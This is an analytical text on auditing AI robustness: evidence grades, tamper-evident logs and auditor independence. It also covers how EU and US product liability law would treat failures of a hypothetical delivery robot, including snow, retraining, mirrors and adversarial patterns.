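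*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. For the robot, white-box access is arguably the least useful of the three, because a rerun needs only black-box access, and data provenance, test reports and change history all come under outside-the-box access.

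Engineers already produce many of these records for their own purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* lists inference logs of individual outputs, identifiers for each version of a dataset, and run numbers that let someone reconstruct how a model was made. Connecting these records is the step makers most easily skip. A log that identifies the model only as "pedestrian detector, latest version" is of little use a year later, when the latest version may be a different model.

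System logs also miss much of what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Suppose the log shows that the robot alerted its remote supervisor at 14:02:10 and received no reply. The entry would be the same whether the supervisor was asleep, which would point to the supervisor's carelessness, or was watching thirty robots with six alerts on the screen, which would point to the employer's.

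### Internal and external audits

An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit. They usually have better access than outsiders, and they can find a fault before the product goes on sale. But Verma and colleagues note that firms rarely share the results with outsiders, and that the public doesn't regard such audits as independent. An external audit involves regulators, standards bodies, audit firms, researchers or campaigners. If it happens only after release, a fault may harm people until the auditors find it.

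Most external auditors of algorithms are hired by the company they examine, and an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Verma and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing external audit reports as objective. A report commissioned by the robot's maker can still be correct, but a court would want to know who chose the auditor, who paid and whether the maker could stop publication.

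Some external audits need no cooperation from the system's maker. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, by comparing its predictions with public records. This worked because there were thousands of predictions and outcomes to compare. An expert acting for one injured pedestrian has only one outcome to examine, and so depends much more on the maker's records.

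The records an audit depends on may never have been written, and even an independent auditor cannot recover a dataset description that does not exist. According to Verma and colleagues, AI developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, and few sectors specify or enforce what they must write down.

### Why an unaltered log can still mislead

Suppose the robot writes ten log entries a second and its maker stores them. Without further protection, an employee with the right password could delete an entry and nobody would notice. A common protection gives each entry $r_i$ a fingerprint $h_i$, a short number that the software calculates from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

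$$h_i=H(r_i,\;h_{i-1}).$$

The function $H$ is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same result. If someone changes entry 500, fingerprint 500 and every later one change too. The maker could still recalculate the chain from that entry onward, so the method works only if an outsider, such as an insurer, regularly receives a copy of the latest fingerprint. The altered chain would then not match the insurer's copy, and the insurer never needs to see the entries. If the robot sends a fingerprint every minute, the maker has at most a minute to falsify an entry undetected.

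*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) builds protections of this kind into a protocol for auditing AI agents. The protocol grades evidence by who could have falsified it without being detected.

| Grade | Type of record | Falsification that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of what it did | By anyone, including the system |
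| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | By the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | By the provider, before the witness receives the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records from protected hardware that certifies which software ran | By someone who has broken the hardware's protection |

After the Tallinn collision, Starship cited its telemetry to show that the robot had waited beside the road. If only Starship stores that telemetry and no outsider holds fingerprints of it, it is grade 1 evidence. It may be accurate, but the police would need something else, such as street camera footage, to confirm it. Grade 3 evidence also has limits, since it proves which software ran but not that the software behaved correctly.

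None of these grades measures whether the log is complete. Suppose the robot in the stroller accident logs only detections above 0.6, the confidence threshold that the update introduced. If the detector recognises the stroller with a confidence of 0.55, the software writes no entry. Every entry is genuine and every fingerprint matches, but the log gives the false impression that the detector missed the stroller. An examiner who relied on it would blame the model instead of the update.

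Ghanem and Al-Bander report on a company that monitors public web addresses by storing fingerprints of their contents. Its register covered 3,413 addresses and 4,734 observations. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were correct only for the part that the software had read, so stronger protection against tampering would not have solved the problem.

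Their remedy is to attach a declaration of scope to every record that an audit's conclusions depend on. The declaration states whether the observation finished, what the record was drawn from, and what was left out and why. Without it, a record can support conclusions only about what it contains. For the robot, a declaration might read "camera detections, 14:00 to 14:05, none below 0.6 confidence", which would prompt an examiner to ask for the rest.

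A declaration can be wrong, so it needs checking. If the camera takes ten images a second, a minute of operation should produce 600 numbered entries, so a log with 587 is missing 13. Numbering can't reveal events that the logger wasn't programmed to record. For those, an examiner needs a source outside the robot's software, such as a bump sensor with its own memory or a passing bus's camera.

### How independent the examiner is

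Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade auditors in two respects, the first of which is who controls them. Self-review gets 0, a team in the same organisation gets 1, an outside firm paid by the audited company gets 2, and an auditor with enforceable access whom a third party appoints and pays gets 3. They give grade 3 to notified bodies, the organisations that assess some products before sale under EU law. That looks too high, because a provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, which is grade 2 by their own test.

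The second is whether the auditor's tools share components with the system under examination. Suppose the claimant's expert uses software to check whether a person was visible in the robot's camera image, and that software contains a detector from the robot's supplier. It may well miss the same person. Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. If $n$ reviewers make errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, they are worth about

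$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. A human expert who checks the image personally shares no software with the robot, although a person may also struggle with the hardest images.

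An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. To see what this implies, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the audited system missed. They multiplied the auditor's chance of noticing the fault by the chance of reporting it, and set the result to zero if the available records could not reveal the fault. For an internal team whose AI tool comes from the same model family as the audited system, they assumed a 9.9% chance of noticing and a 60% chance of reporting, which gives about 5.9%. The table shows the results for whichever of four types of fault is hardest to find.

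| Audit | Control, tools, evidence | Overall grade | Chance of finding and reporting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated tools, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's tools, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
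| Internal team, unrelated tools, certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |

Nobody measured these chances, so an expert report shouldn't present them as detection rates. The zeros are more informative than the other figures because they don't depend on the assumed chances. If someone has rewritten the log and the log is the only evidence, even the best auditor will find nothing. The last two rows also show a weakness in the grading, because the audit with the lower grade does better. A lawyer should therefore ask for all three grades and, better still, ask the questions behind them.

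### The AI Act's record duties

The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to create and keep some of these records.

| Provision | Who | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Write the technical documentation | See Article 18 |
| Article 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging for the system's lifetime | See Articles 19 and 26 |
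| Article 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation and related papers | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep logs under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep logs under its control | Six months |

Article 11 requires the technical documentation to contain at least the elements in Annex IV, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. In its 2024 wording, Annex IV requires the system's purpose and version, its design, the origin and selection of its training data, its cybersecurity measures and the changes made during its lifecycle. It also requires test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed. If the robot's maker ran the 3,000-crossing test twenty times and only the last run was clean, the documentation should include all twenty reports. The 2026 amendments simplify these duties for smaller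 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists all the documents that a provider must keep for ten years. The list includes the technical documentation, the documents on quality management, the decisions of notified bodies, any changes those bodies approved and the declaration of conformity. Neither this list nor Annex IV requires a working copy of each old model version, so a provider could comply with both and still be unable to rerun the detector that was in use on the day of the accident.

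Article 12 sets few specific requirements for what logs must contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows that logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. These include the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide, wrongly presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify whether logs must include sensor inputs, so a provider could plausibly argue that detections and speeds are enough.

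Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 also does not require logs to be protected against tampering. Ordinary logs on the provider's own server, grade 1 in their protocol, satisfy the article.

The retention periods are poorly suited to accident claims. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If a robot injures someone on 1 March and she first contacts a lawyer in October, the maker may already have lawfully deleted the logs. The design documents will still exist, but they can't show what the robot did that day. A longer period could be "appropriate" for a machine that moves among the public, since injuries and disputes can take months to emerge, but the article initially leaves that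 judgement to the provider.

The duties also cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. If the robots send all their logs to the maker's servers, the restaurant that uses them may have none to keep.

The right to inspect belongs mainly to public authorities. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its documentation available to the national competent authorities, and Article 21 of the 2024 text requires it to give them access to its logs on a reasoned request. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data where their work requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Notified bodies examine the technical documentation of the systems they assess. None of these articles gives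 an injured person a right to inspect, and that person will usually need a court order to obtain the records.

These duties apply from the same dates as Article 15, December 2027 and August 2028. Articles 11 and 12 belong to the same set of requirements as Article 15, so they will presumably also apply to the delivery robot indirectly, through the machinery regulation.

### A catalogue of requirements for robustness audits

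The record-keeping duties don't specify how to audit robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues published a catalogue of 44 requirements for such audits in October 2026. In their terms, a test produces an observation, for example that the detector was right on 89% of images from snowy streets. An auditor starts with a claim, such as "the robot detects at least 95% of people in snowfall", and judges whether the tests, logs and documents together are good enough to support it.

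The researchers began with 2,890 search results. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts independently, read 606 papers in full and kept 74 after a quality check. From these papers they derived 43 requirements. They invited 1,720 people with relevant experience, found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. They received 143 responses and used 128. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". By the researchers' own criteria, 41 requirements had strong support and the other two had support. They added a 44th requirement because two respondents had raised a problem that the literature review had missed.

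The catalogue covers the organisation of an audit as well as its technical content. For the delivery robot, the most relevant requirements would be:

- a defined claim, with the system's boundaries, the disturbances covered and a justification for anything left out
- an access policy that lists the data, documents, code and logs the auditor may see
- an independent auditor with no conflict of interest
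- records of where the data came from and how anyone processed them
- logs of inputs, outputs, errors and updates where a diagnosis needs them
- a new assessment when the model, the data or the surroundings change
- an account of outside models, data and services, and of how limited access to them restricts the conclusion

The last of these, the late addition, matters to any robot maker that buys its detector, because the maker's own files may contain nothing about the detector's training data. An honest auditor would then have to report that they can't support a conclusion about that part.

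The catalogue is a sensible checklist, but the support for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only 8.3% of the people invited responded, and people interested in robustness audits were probably more likely to respond. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit "should" document its limits, because agreeing did not commit them to anything. The search terms required a mention of practitioners and of interviews or surveys, which the researchers acknowledge could have excluded relevant studies. The catalogue cites only five works to support logging, which an accident claim depends on heavily, compared with about fifty for defining the audit's scope. Most importantly, nobody has yet used the catalogue in a real audit, so there is no evidence that following it helps audits find more faults.

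One requirement is that the model's behaviour should be explainable enough to support the audit. This need not conflict with the distinction between auditability and explainability, because some audits need less explanation than others. Checking whether the robot detects people in snow doesn't require explaining individual outputs, but checking whether the detector relies on pavement colour probably does.

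### What critics say about audits

Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in 1996 that an audit is "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted by Verma and colleagues). On this view, an organisation reshapes its work to give auditors something to inspect, and work that produces tidy evidence becomes more important than work that is hard to check. The robot's maker can prove that it held a safety meeting every month much more easily than it can prove that anyone there thought about mirrors. A firm that expects an audit may therefore spend its money on minutes and templates, and may end up with excellent records for a bad product.

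The objection applies to much of the material above. A firm could satisfy many of the 44 requirements by writing documents, and an audit with the highest grades could address a pointless question. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". The best reply is to make the audit depend on the product's behaviour. If the auditor picks the crossings, brings the mirror and counts the failures, paperwork can't improve the result. Such tests cost more than reading files, and makers can still prepare for them if they know the conditions in advance. Power's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an audit that consists only of documents. Records are still needed, because after an accident there may be no other way to find out what happened.

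Makers also object that audits expose trade secrets. Training data and model parameters can be a firm's most valuable property, and an expert who sees them may later work for a competitor. But much of an examination doesn't require handing them over. An expert can rerun the model on the maker's premises without copying it, and a duty of confidentiality can protect what must be disclosed. The AI Act limits disclosure in a similar way, giving access to documents and data first and to source code only if those prove insufficient. Protected hardware could also certify that the model under test has the same fingerprint as the one in the robot, without revealing its parameters. These measures answer the objection for most of the seven items in the examiner's list. Data provenance is harder, because a summary that withholds the training images may not reveal that they lack snow.

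People who have no part in the dispute may object on privacy grounds, because a robot that stores everything its camera receives keeps footage of every passer-by on its route. Toreini and colleagues note that auditability usually reduces privacy, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that better evidence requires keeping more records for longer. They suggest limiting tamper protection to the records that an audit's conclusions would depend on.

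A maker could go further and have the robot delete video after a few minutes unless an event triggers the robot to save it, as many dashboard cameras do. If the only trigger is the detector reporting a person nearby, the robot will delete the video of the cases in which the detector failed. A bump sensor or a sudden change in speed is a better trigger because neither depends on the model. Even so, a pedestrian who falls while jumping out of the robot's way, without touching it, might set off neither. She would need a button or a phone number to get the operator to save the recording before the robot overwrites it.

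## When a lack of robustness makes a product defective

With good records, an examiner can show that the robot's detector missed the passer-by, and that it misses similar people in a third of restaged crossings. A court then has to decide whether a robot that fails this often is defective. Courts ask how safe people may expect the product to be, or what the maker could reasonably have done to make it safer. No EU or US liability law sets a maximum failure rate.

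### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products cause, even if they were careful. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", and the older directive, from 1985, covers only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction published in May 2026 fixed this.

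Courts will have to apply both laws for years. The robot in the Tallinn collision was already in service in October 2026, so the 1985 law governs any product liability claim about it. Two robots of the same model can fall under different laws if one went into service in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

The new Directive expressly counts software as a product. Under recital 13, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and an AI system's developer counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the Directive doesn't cover bad advice in an e-book. A delivery robot would be a product anyway because it is a physical object, so the change matters more to a firm that supplies only the pedestrian detector. A delivery firm that builds robots purely for its own use is also a manufacturer, so it can't avoid liability by never selling them. Free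 and open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside any business, but a maker that builds such software into a robot is liable for the software's defects.

The Directive covers only some kinds of damage. If the robot knocks a woman down, breaking her wrist and phone and destroying the only copy of her holiday photographs, she can claim for all of it, including the wages she loses while her wrist heals. Medically recognised psychological harm also counts as injury. A café that loses customers because the robot is blocking the door can't claim, because its loss is purely financial. A bus company can't claim for a dented bus, because the Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The Directive also excludes damage to the robot itself, invasions of privacy and discrimination, although other laws may provide compensation for them. A manufacturer can't use a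 contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

### The safety the public may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than "a person is entitled to expect". Recital 30 makes this an objective test, based on what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than on the victim's own expectations. People can be entitled to more safety than they actually expect. If delivery robots hit someone every week, residents would soon expect collisions, but they would still be entitled to safer robots.

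The court must consider all the circumstances. Several of those listed in Article 7 concern robustness.

| Circumstance | What it could mean for the robot |
|---|---|
| Presentation and instructions | A brochure that shows the robot in snow is evidence that people may expect it to be safe there |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | The robot will meet children, distracted adults and bad weather |
| Ability to learn after sale | The maker remains liable for dangerous behaviour that the robot learns later |
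| Effect of connected products | The robot should cope with faulty data from a traffic-light system it relies on |
| Safety and cybersecurity requirements | Weak protection against known attacks counts against the robot |
| Recalls and similar measures | A recall is evidence of a defect but doesn't prove one |
| A purpose of preventing damage | A collision alarm sold as a separate product should raise the alarm |

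A maker chooses the domain and tolerance of the robustness claim in its test report. But under Article 7, the domain depends largely on foreseeable use, and the court in effect decides the tolerance. A maker that tested its robot only on dry streets can't exclude snow from the domain if snow was foreseeable where the robot works.

According to recital 31, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. That is particularly sensible for a pavement robot, because the people it may hit never see its manual. But under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

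The test is flexible, which makes its results hard to predict. *All Agents Created Equal?*, Lerch's study of liability for software under the 1985 law and the proposal for the new one, notes that some German scholars call the expected level of safety an empty formula. German courts make this standard more concrete by weighing the size of the danger against the cost of preventing it. This is close to the method that US courts use for design defects.

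### Three kinds of defect in US law

US product liability is mostly state law, so the rules vary by state. The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), recognises defects in manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings.

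A product has a **manufacturing defect** if it departs from its intended design, however careful the factory was. For example, a robot has a manufacturing defect if the factory fitted its camera crookedly or if its copy of the detector became corrupted during installation.

A **design defect** affects every robot built to the same plan. Under the *Restatement*, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. A **warning defect** exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

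Courts compare designs by weighing risk against utility. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots injures twelve people a year, with an average harm of \$40,000, and a distance sensor would prevent nine of those injuries. Over a robot's four-year life, the sensor would prevent

$$9\times4\times\$40{,}000=\$1.44\text{ million}$$

of harm across the fleet. At \$500 per robot, the sensors cost \$0.5 million, so leaving them out looks unreasonable. At \$2,000 per robot they cost \$2 million, and the maker has a serious argument. These numbers are invented, and a jury would hardly calculate so exactly, but they show what each side needs to prove.

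The same method can defeat a claim. Adversarial training might prevent one injury a year from printed patterns, but it isn't a reasonable alternative if it also makes the detector less accurate on ordinary images and causes five other injuries. The claimant would do better to propose the distance sensor, which works whatever is printed on the wall.

Some states, including California, also let a claimant prove a design defect by showing that a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This consumer-expectations test resembles Article 7 and works best where everyday experience is a sufficient guide. Jurors can decide without an engineer's help that a robot should not drive into a clearly visible person in daylight, but they have no comparable intuition about how a detector should respond to faint changes in pixel values.

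Dickinson thinks that existing law can handle most accidents with AI, but he accepts that some are difficult, such as when a truck accelerates into a traffic jam because its software mistakes the stopped cars for scenery, or a robotic delivery vehicle recognises a pedestrian in low light too late. There may be no single line of code to blame. The difficulty is smaller than it seems if the claimant can show that a different sensor or a lower speed would have prevented the accident, because she then doesn't have to explain the network's parameters. If she can't, Dickinson sees two main options. The law can leave her without compensation, or it can extend to cases like hers the truly strict liability that now applies to manufacturing defects.

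### When US courts treat AI software as a product

These tests apply only to products, and US defendants often argue that software is a service or a form of speech. The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son took his own life. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters and people. The company, its founders and Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims and that the app wasn't a product.

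The judge let nearly all the claims continue. She reasoned that the app counts as a product to the extent that the claims concern defects in its design, such as missing safeguards, and not the ideas or expressions in its messages (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*). A Florida state court had made the same distinction in 2022 in a case about the ride-hailing app Lyft (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The *Garcia* judge also allowed the claim against Google to proceed, because she found that the allegations supported the theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google denies having created, designed or managed the app.

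*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so she decided only that such a claim is possible, not that the app was defective. A request to take the question to a higher court failed in July 2025, according to The National Law Review. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has since settled.

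Later cases have not settled the question either. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the courts as still undecided on whether such features are products. In April, a federal judge allowed a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide to continue. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the dispute was about a parallel case in a state court.

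Google argued the opposite in May 2026, in a motion to dismiss another suit over a suicide. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google claimed that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. Legislators could resolve the dispute. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

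Ulmer and his co-authors see a trend in these rulings toward asking whether a particular feature works like the safeguards and controls that product liability already covers, rather than whether software in general is a product. A pedestrian detector fits that description much better than a chatbot does, because its output, such as "no person, confidence 0.9", is a signal to the brakes and not an expression of ideas. The robot itself is a physical product. A supplier that sells only the detector software could still dispute whether the software is a product under US law, but its argument would be weaker than Google's.

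### Snow, retraining and the mirror

In version (b), the firm trained the detector on dry streets, and the robot hits someone in snow. If the firm sold the robot for use in Helsinki, the claimant has a strong case under Article 7, because winter there is foreseeable and the public may expect a vehicle on the pavement to stop for people or stay indoors. If a customer took a robot meant for Seville to Finland, the firm has a better defence but could still be liable, because customers move equipment and it occasionally snows in warm cities. A US claimant could propose an alternative design in which the robot parks itself when its camera detects snow. She might also allege a warning defect if nobody told the operator about this limitation.

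Version (c) is the hardest for the claimant. The old model would have detected her, but the retrained one is just as accurate overall, so comparing the two proves little. She has to show that the new model, judged on its own, is not safe enough, which she could do if the scene was simple, such as one adult crossing an empty street at noon. In the US, she would also struggle to present the old model as a reasonable alternative design, since it would have injured someone else instead.

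She might try to call the miss a manufacturing defect. Lerch considers a similar argument, that software that doesn't meet its specification is like a machine that doesn't match its blueprint. If the specification were "detect every person within five metres", each miss would then be a defect, regardless of the cost of preventing it. Lerch doesn't expect this view to prevail and treats incorrect software as a design defect. Makers could also easily avoid the argument by writing "detect 98% of people within five metres", a specification the model would meet even if it missed two people in a hundred.

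In version (d), the passer-by is carrying a large mirror. The maker will argue that nobody could foresee this, since few people carry mirrors along a pavement. But people often carry ladders, balloons, cellos and Christmas trees there, so whether the accident was foreseeable depends on whether the court asks about mirrors or about bulky objects in general. Asking about bulky objects is fairer, because the maker needs only one solution for all these cases, such as stopping when something solid is ahead.

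A US claimant still has to choose her alternative design carefully. A laser distance sensor may also fail, because a mirror can deflect its beam. An ultrasonic sensor would probably detect the glass. If she proposes the wrong sensor, the maker can restage the accident and show that a machine with that sensor would have hit her too.

### When somebody attacks the robot

The prankster who put up the printed pattern in version (a) is liable, and the maker may be too. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's act that helped cause the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If liable, the maker therefore owes the injured person full compensation and bears the risk that the prankster cannot be found or cannot pay.

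This rule applies only if the product was defective to begin with. Recital 55 refers to a vulnerability that makes a product less safe than the public may expect, and not every weakness does. If the prankster had pushed the robot down the stairs onto someone, few people would blame its design. The injured person's own fault, by contrast, can reduce or eliminate her claim. She may get less compensation if she wore the pattern to see whether the robot would stop, but not if it happened to be the design on her coat.

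In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) discussed a similar case, in which a consumer drone causes injury because an adversarial example fooled its image recognition. They left open whether the maker would be liable under US law. Courts had generally not held software vendors liable for attacks on their software, and there was no industry standard for distinguishing careful development from careless development. The drone might combine a model from university researchers, open-source code and a commercial cloud service, which would make it hard to tell which component failed.

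The EU AI Act now requires providers of high-risk systems to address attacks, including adversarial examples, where appropriate. Once such a duty binds a product's maker, breaching it can lead a court to presume that the product is defective. But no standard yet specifies how many attacks a detector must withstand.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022), in *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, examined attacks on surgical robots under Danish law and the 1985 directive. They argue that a patient may expect an operation to fail only through human error or a technical fault, not because an attacker interfered with the robot. They also found that Danish law hardly distinguishes between accidents and attacks, which helps patients because an attacker is often impossible to identify. Similarly, Article 15 of the AI Act may classify a prankster's pattern and a shop's identical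 decoration differently, but a person hit by the pavement robot can bring the same claim in both cases.

US law is more favorable to the defendant, because a third party's crime can break the chain of causation if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. In a Florida case over a mass shooting that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A robot maker would find this argument harder to use. It couldn't have predicted this particular prankster, but researchers have published work on fooling image recognition for many years, and pranks on unattended machines are unsurprising.

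### Two arguments that prove too much

Adversarial examples invite two sweeping arguments with opposite conclusions. The first makes every product with a machine-learning model defective:

1. Every model that makes any errors on test data has adversarial examples.
2. An adversarial example can make the robot hit someone.
3. The public is entitled to a robot that nobody can cause to hit someone.
4. Therefore every robot with such a model is defective.

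Siva Kumar and colleagues take the first premise from a 2018 paper by Gilmer and co-authors. The premise is plausible for the image models on sale, but an adversarial example can exist without being a practical danger. Some alterations work only if the attacker can edit the image file, which a prankster on the pavement can't do. The second premise is false for a robot whose distance sensor stops it regardless of the detector's output.

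The third premise is the worst because it requires products to be absolutely safe. Anyone with pliers can cut a car's brake line, but that doesn't make cars defective. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would not help the person injured in snow. She has to show that the defect caused her injury, and the robot's weakness to printed patterns did not cause it.

The second argument protects every maker:

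1. Nobody knows how to remove all adversarial examples from a useful image detector.
2. The public isn't entitled to expect the impossible.
3. Therefore a weakness to adversarial examples never makes a robot defective.

Both premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A maker that can't remove every weakness can often remove many, for example through adversarial training. The first premise is also only about the detector, whereas the legal question is whether the robot is defective. A maker with an imperfect detector can add a sensor, reduce the robot's speed or keep it away from schools. If none of that makes the robot safe enough, the maker can decide not to sell it. Lerch cites a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice to support the point that some products cannot be made safe enough and should stay off the market.

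Danish law gives the second argument some support. Under it, a product is not defective if its danger is both known and unavoidable, and a smoker with cancer lost a case against a tobacco company on this ground. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, who describe this test, doubt that the maker of a surgical robot could pass it. The public doesn't know that attackers can interfere with such a robot, and a general awareness that computers are vulnerable isn't specific enough. Many attacks are also preventable. The most plausible exception is an attack that takes control of the robot through the hospital's network, which the maker doesn't run.

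A robot maker would have even more trouble with this test than a cigarette maker. Unlike a smoker, a pedestrian who walks past a robot hasn't chosen to use the product and has probably never heard of adversarial examples.

Both arguments leave out how difficult the attack is. The public may well expect the robot to withstand a pattern that a teenager can download and print at home. But if the attack took a laboratory six months and a stolen copy of the model, the maker has a good case that the robot was as safe as anyone could demand. The cost of protection also matters, explicitly under the US test and in practice in Germany.

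### Whether a rule-based alternative raises the standard

Engineers can sometimes choose between writing explicit rules and training a model, and Lerch argues that this choice affects liability. If a maker writes explicit rules for a safety feature, a court will in effect require them to be correct, because fixing a bug usually costs little compared with an injury. If the maker trains a model, nobody can prove it correct, so the court will ask only whether the maker tested it enough. Lerch worries that makers could then choose machine learning to escape the stricter standard. He proposes accepting an approximate solution only where computing a correct one would take too many resources or be impossible. As a rule of thumb, he says engineers should explicitly code any feature the law requires.

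The robot has parts of both kinds. Nobody has managed to write rules that reliably recognise a person in an image, because people vary too much in shape, clothing and position, so there is no correct rule-based design to compare with the trained detector. The emergency stop does have such a design. A programmer can write the rule "Stop if anything solid is less than a metre ahead" in a few lines and check it thoroughly, at little cost. A maker that left out this rule and trained a model to decide when to make an emergency stop would have trouble defending that choice, because the rule is what US law calls a reasonable alternative design.

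Lerch is right that an available rule can raise the standard, but only for the functions that rules can perform. He was writing about the earlier proposal, and his other claim, that choosing machine learning lowers the standard, is doubtful under the new Directive. Article 7 concerns the safety of the product, and a pedestrian may expect the same safety from a robot whatever method its engineers used. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

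Lerch himself points out that correct code doesn't guarantee safety either. If the specification has the robot start braking one metre from a person, but the robot needs two metres to stop, it can hit someone even though the program has no errors. Sensors can also fail. If mud on a sensor makes the measured distance wrong, a correct braking rule won't prevent a collision.

### The state-of-knowledge defence

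Under Article 11(1)(e), a maker can escape liability for a defective product by proving that, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market or while the maker still controlled it. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the maker's own engineers knew. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja read the similar defence in the 1985 directive as referring to the knowledge of the whole industry, and call the burden of proof "incredibly high".

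When a product lacks robustness, the defence depends largely on how specifically one describes the defect. The maker will say that nobody had seen this printed pattern before, which may be true. The claimant will answer that the defect is the detector's weakness to printed patterns in general. The claimant's description fits the law better, because the test in Article 11 is whether the maker could have discovered the defectiveness, which is the product's lack of safety, not one particular input that reveals it. Siva Kumar and colleagues date the first demonstrations of attacks on machine learning to 2004. If the maker could have found the weakness by holding a few dozen patterns in front of the camera, the defence should fail.

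The same reasoning applies to the other versions. Engineers have long known that models can fail in conditions missing from their training data, so the defence is hopeless in the snow version and weak in the mirror version. It is also weak in the retraining version, because comparing the two models on the same images would have shown that they miss different people. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that even attacks through previously unknown security holes are foreseeable. They would reserve the defence for extraordinary cases, such as future attacks with quantum computers.

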